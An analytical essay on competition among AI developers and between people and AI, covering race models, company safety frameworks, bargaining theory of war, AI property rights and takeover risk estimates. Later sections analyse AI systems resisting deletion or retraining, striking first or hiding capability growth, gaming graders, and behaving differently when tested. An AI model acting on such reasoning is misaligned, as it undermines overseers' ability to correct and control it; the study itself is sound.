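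The remaining option is to restrict the competition itself. In the business example, the restriction could be mild. An authority that took 1.67% of the hoarders' wealth each year would cut their growth to 18%, and the donors' share would stop falling. A rule against fraud could also keep dishonest AIs from undercutting an honest one, if the authority catches enough of them. In the simulated marketplace of Yang and colleagues, sellers made up fewer product features once false claims cost them sales.

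Such an authority has to reach every competitor, or the hoarders will move their money to wherever it has no power. Bostrom therefore argued in 2004 that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent competition from removing what people care about. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), he used "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve, but it could be good, bad or neutral. Hanson likewise wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era will determine whether they strip their surroundings or use them sustainably.

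A mild tax might not be enough, and stronger measures are more dangerous. Carlsmith mentions bans on creating agents with locust-like values, and limits on reproduction, technology, military power and the settlement of space. Whoever enforced these would need great foresight and control, and might use that control for other purposes. Even a well-meaning authority could cause stagnation, or protect its friends from competitors as guilds and monopolies do. Carlsmith finds these prospects frightening but still thinks the best futures would require a lot of restriction, at least on locust-like agents.

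How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting to restrain competition depends partly on how badly unrestricted competition would go. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%, in which case whoever reached a star system first could hold it with few resources. On this view, leaving locust-like agents alone would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. If that is right, and a permanent tyranny would lose all of the future's value, then an authority with more than a one-in-five chance of becoming one would do more harm than good on average, even if it completely solved the problem of locust-like agents. The commenter still favoured serious precautions for as long as people don't know whether attack or defence has the advantage.

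## Do rival developers and governments weaken the limits on AI?

No global authority restrains AI competition today, so the limits are mostly ones that developers and governments have set for themselves. Each limit puts a developer at some disadvantage, even if only a few weeks' delay for testing, and the developer can't be sure that its rivals will accept the same. Economists and AI researchers have modelled when a developer in this position would give up its safeguards, and the events of 2026 are a rough test of those models.

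### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

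Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all n teams are equally careful, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, or se/μ = 1/n, which gives

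s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Extra rivals make corner-cutting more tempting because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it expects to bear less of the added risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

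Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. These are the risks of disaster at an enmity of 1 when μ is 2, which makes skill count for more:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is public, the second-placed team would drop all its precautions to overtake the leader. The leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than the size of its lead. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know how it ranks can't judge as precisely what it would gain by taking fewer precautions.

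More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is less likely with more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The percentages are only illustrative, since nobody can measure μ or e for real laboratories. The model also has a single winner and lets each team choose only once, while real developers release AI systems every few months and can respond to one another.

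### A prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model of competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. The paper assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, including those that stayed out of the race.

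As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share of its budget on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

A simple example shows how that can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe is 12% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 1,000 = −32, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But losing to a rival is worth −120, so a firm that expects somebody to build AGI would rather build it itself.

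This could explain why heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That fits the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other developers. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

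The model also suggests that rationing computing power could make AGI less safe in a market with few developers. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in limiting the number of competitors, or in a cautious public project that encourages private firms to slow down.

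### Stopping together

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask what makes such coordination hard.

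In the model, two firms keep improving their technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While the leading firm keeps developing, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops still earns money from what it has already built.

Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival paused, but carries a 2% risk of disaster. The firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, the gain falls to 1% while the risk stays at 2%, and the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival does too.

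If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk first equals the gain. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, as the only firm still developing the technology, will also prefer to stop. The firms still take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further.

This arrangement can fail if it takes a firm a long time to learn that its rival has stopped. Stopping first then means falling behind for too long, and one possible outcome in the model is that both firms race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every outcome in the model ends in disaster, even if both are reasonable. At moderate levels of trust, faster news can make things worse for a while, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

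In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of rivals' capabilities is dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's result doesn't contradict this, because they studied knowledge of whether a rival has stopped. An inspector who confirms that a training run has stopped, without revealing how good the last AI system was, would help in both papers' models.

Verification may help less near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race whose winner gains a decisive advantage. It finds that verification slows development but creates instability in the final stage, when one side might make a sudden push to win.

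### What companies promise if rivals don't

AI companies publish safety frameworks, voluntary policies that link more dangerous capabilities to stronger safeguards. In the first version of its framework, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment, regardless of what anyone else did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

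Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, similarly argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

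The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. What it promises about delay depends on its rivals. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
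| Every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, has strong safeguards | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safeguards |
| Rivals are close, and some have weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic has no commitment that covers a close race with careless rivals, where the models predict the most corner-cutting, but it has added some procedural checks. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' systems create the risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. Its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must also approve the decision.

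Other developers had similar clauses earlier. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

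Besides rivalry, Anthropic's (2026) post announcing the change gave two reasons that would apply even to a company with no competitors. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Second, some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable intelligence agencies, might be impossible without government help.

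Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and committed to maintaining or improving them. It gave up a promise about future models. Dropping that promise is weaker evidence that limits are eroding than removing a working safeguard would be, but the promise mattered most for the models that would be most dangerous.

The reasoning behind the change also conflicts with a result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In their model, if one firm convincingly commits to safer and slower development, its competitors feel less pressure and slow down too. Anthropic expects careless rivals to continue at full speed. The example with the 3% gain shows how both could be right. Early in a race, when the gain exceeds the risk, a firm keeps going regardless of what its rival does. A commitment is more useful later, once the other firms also consider the risk high.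 Anthropic's rivals said in September 2026 that they consider it high, which strengthens the case for a unilateral commitment.

### The Defense Department's demand

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic refused to relax a different set of limits. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of people in the United States and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law was not prepared for the forms of surveillance AI made possible.

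The department replied that it had no intention of using the models in these ways, but it argued that the law should decide what the armed forces may do with a product and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. When Anthropic would not give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department for use on classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement contained protections against the same two uses.

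Anthropic accepted a large loss rather than remove a limit, so competitive pressure doesn't always lead a company to weaken its limits. But the department was able to break with Anthropic partly because other companies sold comparable models, so competition gave it more power over the limits than it would have had with a sole supplier. The pressure in this case came from a government, which people usually expect to impose limits on AI companies.

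### Restraint at a price

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which anyone could then download and run beyond the company's control. The Next Web reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot accepted this lower score in a market where customers compare test results, but the sacrifice was limited, because the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

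Anthropic announced a larger sacrifice on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) set out several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, though no security incident had prompted the delay. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones.

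Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. New shareholders are an obvious source of pressure to hurry.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay helps everyone else, which is a separate question from how much it sets Anthropic back. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

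The 14-day waiting period looks more useful. If Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, the model predicts it would delay AI that can fully automate that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei also proposed, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

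The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks all this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver should stop, whereas Amodei proposes slowing to about 85 km/h.

Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post about the announcement, disagreed about whether the pause showed restraint. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training a set of models and would use the computers for the next stage of work. Another replied that an employee would probably expose this if it were true. A third defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether, arguing that stopping alone would be a mistake if the company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well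 in its own hands and 60% in anyone else's.

Every developer can use this last argument, which weakens it. If three laboratories each believe they are the most careful, each has a reason to stay ahead, and at least two are wrong. All three might prefer a slower race but be unwilling to slow down alone.

Governments could begin one for them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is a small step toward that. Amodei credits it with advocating independent evaluators inside companies across the industry, much as Anthropic had already promised. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before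 the standards are ready.

Auditors could still provide the prompt, credible information about rivals that Fudenberg and Koh found missing. But the accord does not oblige anyone to stop, and it covers only American companies. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so they consider an international agreement necessary. Amodei, by contrast, rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, so competition between states limits how far even a willing developer will slow down.

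### Customers, courts and catastrophe

Competition can also reward safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. In one documented case of imitation, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months of its publication in 2023. Such frameworks later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

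The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company that stays near the front to set an example also pushes its rivals to develop AI faster. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the example doesn't justify the added speed. He also suspects that some recruits praise a company's safety practices because they want the job.

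Frameworks spread easily in 2023, when complying with them cost little. Anthropic reports that its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons had a reasonable cost, but expects later safeguards to be much harder for one company to afford. The evidence for a race to the top therefore comes mostly from inexpensive measures, unlike the evidence that limits are eroding, which concerns expensive ones.

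Legal liability would make unsafe products more expensive, which works well for moderate harms but less well for harms larger than a company can pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $5 billion by skipping a safety test and releasing its model earlier, but this would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the company could pay for it in full. The expected cost is only $10 million, so releasing early is worth it for society as well. If the accident would cost $100 trillion, the expected cost is $100 billion, and the test is worth doing. But a court can't take more than the company has, so the company's expected loss is only $1 billion, and it still gains by skipping the test.

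*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers a way around this. The same misalignment can cause both small and catastrophic failures, and a developer about to release a system doesn't know which it will get. Well-designed liability for uncertified releases could deter the developer by making it pay for small failures, and so prevent some catastrophic ones too. The argument is sound where the two kinds of failure share a cause. For instance, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage, and a developer afraid of paying for such incidents would have reason to correct the training that encouraged them. Liability would help less with a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious harm, because there would be no small failures to pay for first.

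Customers reward safety mainly when they would bear the harm themselves, as airline passengers would, so they have little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation because he doubts that either is enough alone. Mowshowitz agrees on this point.

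## If AI systems seek power, would they come into conflict with people?

An AI that seeks power will want some of the same things people want, such as electricity, computing capacity, money and influence over decisions. Researchers dispute whether AI systems would seek power at all. If some did, for goals that people don't share, they would be at odds with people, but the two sides would not necessarily fight. Two countries that want the same river usually settle the dispute without violence, and research on the causes of war identifies fairly exact conditions under which such settlements fail.

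### Why a deal usually beats a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight, since war destroys things that both sides want. They could instead agree in advance on roughly the division they expect a war to produce, and share what the fighting would have destroyed.

Suppose people and an AI dispute resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the resources. The winner would take the remaining 80, so each side can expect 40 on average from fighting. Any split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war.

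Suppose people would win a war against an AI with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources and leave the rest to the winner. People do better by accepting any share above p(1 − d) than by fighting, and the AI does better by leaving them any share below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The gap between these shares is always d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The deal may still be a poor one for people. If they had only a 10% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, both sides would prefer peace on any terms that gave people between 8% and 28%.

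Fearon argues that essentially two things can keep rational leaders from reaching a deal. The first is private information. If people and the AI each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from fighting, and no split of 100 gives both of them that much. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. A side can also lose an advantage by proving it has one. For example, if an AI revealed the flaw it would use to shut down a power grid, people would fix the flaw.

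The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one can't trust the other to keep it.

### A war that both sides can see coming

A commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides know all the facts. Suppose people and an AI are competing for a prize worth 100 now and 900 later. Each side would lose 50 by fighting, and whoever wins now also gets the later prize. People would win 60% of the time now but only 10% later, because the AI is getting stronger.

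People can expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 50 = 550 from fighting now. If they wait, they can get at most 100 now. Later, the AI could expect 0.9 × 900 − 50 = 760 from a war, so it will concede no more than 140 of the 900. Waiting is therefore worth at most 100 + 140 = 240 to people, so they fight now.

The AI can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 50 = 350 from that war, so both sides would do better with a binding deal that gave people between 550 and 650 of the total. But most of the people's share would have to come from the later prize, and by then the AI would have no reason to hand over more than 140. People would therefore be right to doubt the deal even if the AI offered it sincerely today.

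Whether peace is possible depends on how much power shifts. If people's chance of winning fell only to 45%, the AI would later concede up to 455. Waiting would then be worth up to 555, and peace would be barely possible.

The two sides in this example fight without hating each other or making a mistake. People attack the AI because of what it will be able to do, regardless of what it has done so far. Some states have attacked rivals that were growing stronger for a similar reason. An AI that foresees the attack has a reason to strike first or to hide how fast it is improving.

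### What would be different about AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this model to AI systems with roughly human-level abilities and goals that conflict with people's. He argues that information and commitment are both especially likely to fail. The AI side could be a single powerful agent, many copies of one agent, or a loose alliance, and it need not have a government.

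Nobody has ever fought a war against AI, so its outcome would be harder to predict than that of a war between countries, where generals can compare budgets, weapons and the results of earlier wars. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it would be to win. The fighting might be over computer networks rather than land, and biological weapons would harm people but not servers. People also have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals, and it may behave in unfamiliar situations in ways that no test revealed. Tests are also less reliable because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, as Paul Christiano pointed out in a November 2026 lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

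Uncertainty would lead to war only if the two sides disagreed about their chances, since two sides that both put the odds at 50% can still split the prize. Goldstein expects them to disagree, partly because an AI may analyse the same evidence differently, and partly because bluffing is more effective when nobody can check. He also thinks many people will regard AI as a docile tool and never consider bargaining with it. This last reason seems the strongest. In the example with 100 at stake, people who are certain of winning expect 80 from a war. If the AI thinks its chance is better than one in four, it expects more than 20, so no split of the 100 can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

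Promises are hard to trust because AI is likely to keep gaining power. Developers can make systems more capable by using more data and computing power, and AI can increasingly help to improve AI. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps, because a gradual shift gives people and AI systems time to adjust their terms. Some apparent jumps may be artifacts of testing, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can show a sudden leap even if the underlying ability grew smoothly. But smooth growth would still make promises hard to trust if it were rapid.

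Some disputes are also about power itself. If people and an AI bargain over an off switch, whichever side gives way will be weaker in every later negotiation. The same applies to letting the AI improve itself, since even limited permission shifts the balance of power a little.

Goldstein then asks what would keep a war from escalating. Countries at war often leave some weapons unused, spare some cities or stop at a border. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this restraint with focal points, conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to respect. In Goldstein's example, the payoffs are:

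| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **People fight a limited war** | 0.4 each | People 0, AI 0.3 |
| **People fight a total war** | People 0.3, AI 0 | 0.1 each |

Each side in a conflict does best to hold back if it expects the other to, and otherwise to fight without restraint. Familiar limits on war help because they apply to both sides. For example, a country spares its enemy's civilians partly to protect its own. An AI may have no civilians or cities to protect, so it may lack this reason for restraint, and the data centres it runs on may be in the middle of human cities.

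Without such limits, a war would be worse, but it might also be less likely. In the bargaining model, the more destructive two sides expect a war to be, the more deals they would both prefer to fighting.

Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and a clear separation between military and civilian AI. He also suggests creating the missing symmetry, for example by publishing a list that matches each city to a computing cluster, or by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Better measurement and slower growth would be useful even if no AI ever took part in negotiations. Giving AI systems a territory is much riskier, because it would hand them an independent base that they would otherwise have to win.

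### Contracts and property for AI

People could try to make peace more profitable instead of trying to make a peace treaty credible. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already can. Their argument requires only that AI systems respond to incentives, whether or not they are conscious.

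One game-theoretic model of this conflict starts from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company that owns a partly misaligned AI has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist. In the model, each side can either attack the other or ignore it. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack because it stops the AI from pursuing its goals.

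| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000. Each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would give a different game.

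Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it. A simple right not to be deleted may also fail, although it makes obedience less harmful to the AI and lets people go on using its work. Suppose the AI would get nothing and people 5,000 without the right, but the AI would get 1,500 and people 3,500 with it. That is enough to keep the peace, since the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting and people only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But if the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The AI would also have to trust people not to withdraw the right later, when keeping it had become a burden.

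Trade could give people and AI systems a reason to avoid conflict, because both sides gain from it. People might, for example, give an AI computing time to use as it likes in return for a cure for a type of cancer. Courts couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But they can enforce smaller contracts, and a side that attacked would lose the benefits of all future ones.

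In the game, attacking a peaceful opponent yields 2,000 more than staying peaceful. If future trade is worth 2,500 to each side, peace is worth 5,500, which is more than the 5,000 from attacking. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade therefore makes peace possible here but doesn't guarantee it, because each side still needs a reason to expect the other to be peaceful. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could provide that reason by acting as a focal point.

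### Would rights make AI too powerful?

An AI that keeps its earnings can buy computing capacity, hire people and pay for research that makes it more capable. Contract and property rights could therefore speed up the shift in power that makes promises hard to trust. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights are less likely to make AI dangerous than this suggests, because the incentive to keep trading is strong. They add that fines and other penalties could deter an AI that has property to lose.

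Whether the incentive is strong enough depends on where the future wealth comes from. In the earlier example, whoever won the first war also got the later prize of 900, so growth made fighting more attractive. Suppose instead that 800 of the 900 comes from trade between people and the AI, and disappears if they fight. A war now is then worth only 0.6 × 200 − 50 = 70 to people. If the AI lets them have 75 of the first 100, they do better by waiting even if they gain nothing later. The AI could expect only 0.9 × 100 − 50 = 40 from a later war, so it has a strong reason to keep trading. Peace therefore no longer depends on a promise, even though the shift in power is as large as before.

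The proposal therefore relies on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people will for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 pages of research or inspect ten machines in an hour, while a person can write one page or inspect one machine. The AI gives up 100 pages of writing for each machine it inspects, while the person gives up only one. So the AI gains by paying someone the value of 50 pages for an inspection, even though it is better at both tasks.

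The argument from comparative advantage shows that trade would be profitable, but it takes for granted that the person already owns land, food and energy, and a war would be about who owns them. If the AI could use those resources to run another copy of itself, the copy would inspect ten machines an hour without needing to be paid. Taking the resources would then be worth more to the AI than trading, unless the losses from fighting were too great.

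Enforcement is also a problem, because a court can fine an AI only as long as somebody can seize its money or switch off its computers. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems, which have some chance of defeating people but also a lot to lose by trying. An AI that was sure of winning might need nothing from people. Rights look most useful before AIs reach that point, but an AI that grows rich through trade could also reach it sooner.

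Rivalry between developers makes the proposal harder to carry out, because a company that let its AI keep part of its earnings would fall behind foreign competitors that took all of their AIs' earnings.

### Influence without a fight

With rights like these, an AI might not need to fight people to gain power. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all wealth and it grows by 20% a year, while people's wealth grows by 5%. The AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 34 years. By then people would be more than five times as rich as when they started, and nobody would have broken a contract. An AI could also gain influence without owning property if people came to rely on it to manage a pension fund or advise a minister.

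This route has advantages for an AI that can wait, since it avoids the damage of a war and the risk of losing one, and people may welcome each step. Fighting becomes more attractive when waiting would be worse. At present, an AI with long-term goals would have good reasons to hurry, because its owner keeps everything it earns and may replace it within months with a successor that may have different goals.

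Competition adds to this pressure. A developer that keeps an old model in service loses customers to rivals with newer ones, so it has to replace its models quickly. Another AI with different goals might also gain control first. Both kinds of rivalry would give an AI a reason to take risks it could otherwise avoid, even if its final goals stayed the same. This is an inference from the bargaining model, and researchers have not observed it. It suggests that developers could reduce the danger somewhat by making replacement less of a threat to an AI, for example by promising to store old models instead of deleting them. An AI that cared only about its task would gain little from such a promise.

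Even if AI systems gained influence gradually, people could still lose control. AI systems that owned half the world's wealth could outbid everyone else for land and energy, and a government that depends on AI for its tax revenue may find AI hard to regulate. People who saw this coming would also have a reason to stop it early, which brings back the commitment problem.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano's definition of an AI takeover covers both routes. In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of this within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, in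 Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down much.

These figures are one expert's judgement, not the output of a model or data set. Christiano's judgement carries some weight because he helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and previously led alignment research at OpenAI. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. Other specialists are less alarmed on average. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave about a 19% chance that people would lose control of future AI, resulting in extinction or a similar disaster. That question was about advanced AI in general rather than the next three years.

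Christiano's reason concerns training. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) explains that developers reward a model for getting a high score, which is different from really helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was Mythos 5's attack on the software project in the British test, where the agent, in his words, "ran into humans as an obstacle".

The example supports only part of the argument, because to take over, an AI would also need goals that last beyond its task and enough ability to win or make resistance pointless. Christiano expects that ability to arrive soon, and told Patel that superintelligence has perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development doesn't slow. If he is right, the bargaining model provides little reassurance, because power would shift faster than people could measure it or agree on terms.

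He also doubts that people would act as one side. Gibbs reports him saying that an AI resisting a government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. Ordinary citizens might not know whether an AI was out of control or a government was abusing it. The two-player models leave out this possibility, which is a serious gap because an AI that can divide its opponents needs much less strength to defeat them.

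Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano expects achieving this security to take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He argues that without better security, an adversary could steal the models of a developer that slowed down at a dangerous moment and race ahead.

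## If AI systems only do what their owners want, could rivalry still lead to war?

Suppose Boudry is right that AI systems have no ambitions of their own, and suppose developers have also made them reliably obedient. No AI would then fight people for its own purposes, but the states that own the systems could still go to war. A government could order its AI to attack a rival, or it could attack because it feared what the rival's AI would soon be able to do.

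*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay that assumes AI systems obey their owners, argues that very capable AI could make war cheaper and peace agreements harder to enforce. Copies of a program cost almost nothing, and a government may believe that a war fought on computer networks would stay there and kill few people. Other countries can detect a missile test, but they may never find a program hidden in their radar systems, so a promise not to plant one is hard to enforce.

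A reader of the essay objected that AI might stay obedient only while its operators limit its power, and that in an arms race they would keep raising the limit, accepting perhaps 5% more risk each time to avoid falling behind. If so, AI would stop obeying during the arms race, when governments were counting on its obedience. Even if AI always obeyed, states could go to war over it in several ways.

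### Striking before a rival gains a lasting lead

As in the bargaining model, a state that expects to fall permanently behind may fight now because it can't rely on its rival's later promises. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think AI could put a state in this position through "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their successors. The first country to manage this might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close, and then develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They argue that an American promise to use such AI only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

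The state that is behind would have poor information when deciding whether to attack. Suppose country A would lose 1,000 if country B gained a lasting lead. A is sure it could stop B's project by sabotage, but it would lose 100 from retaliation and reduced trade. A then does better by attacking whenever it thinks B has more than a 10% chance of gaining that lead. If A judges the odds correctly and attacks at just over 10%, about nine in ten of its attacks will hit projects that would not have given B a lasting lead. B can do the same calculation about A, and each has an extra reason to attack first if it thinks the other is about to attack.

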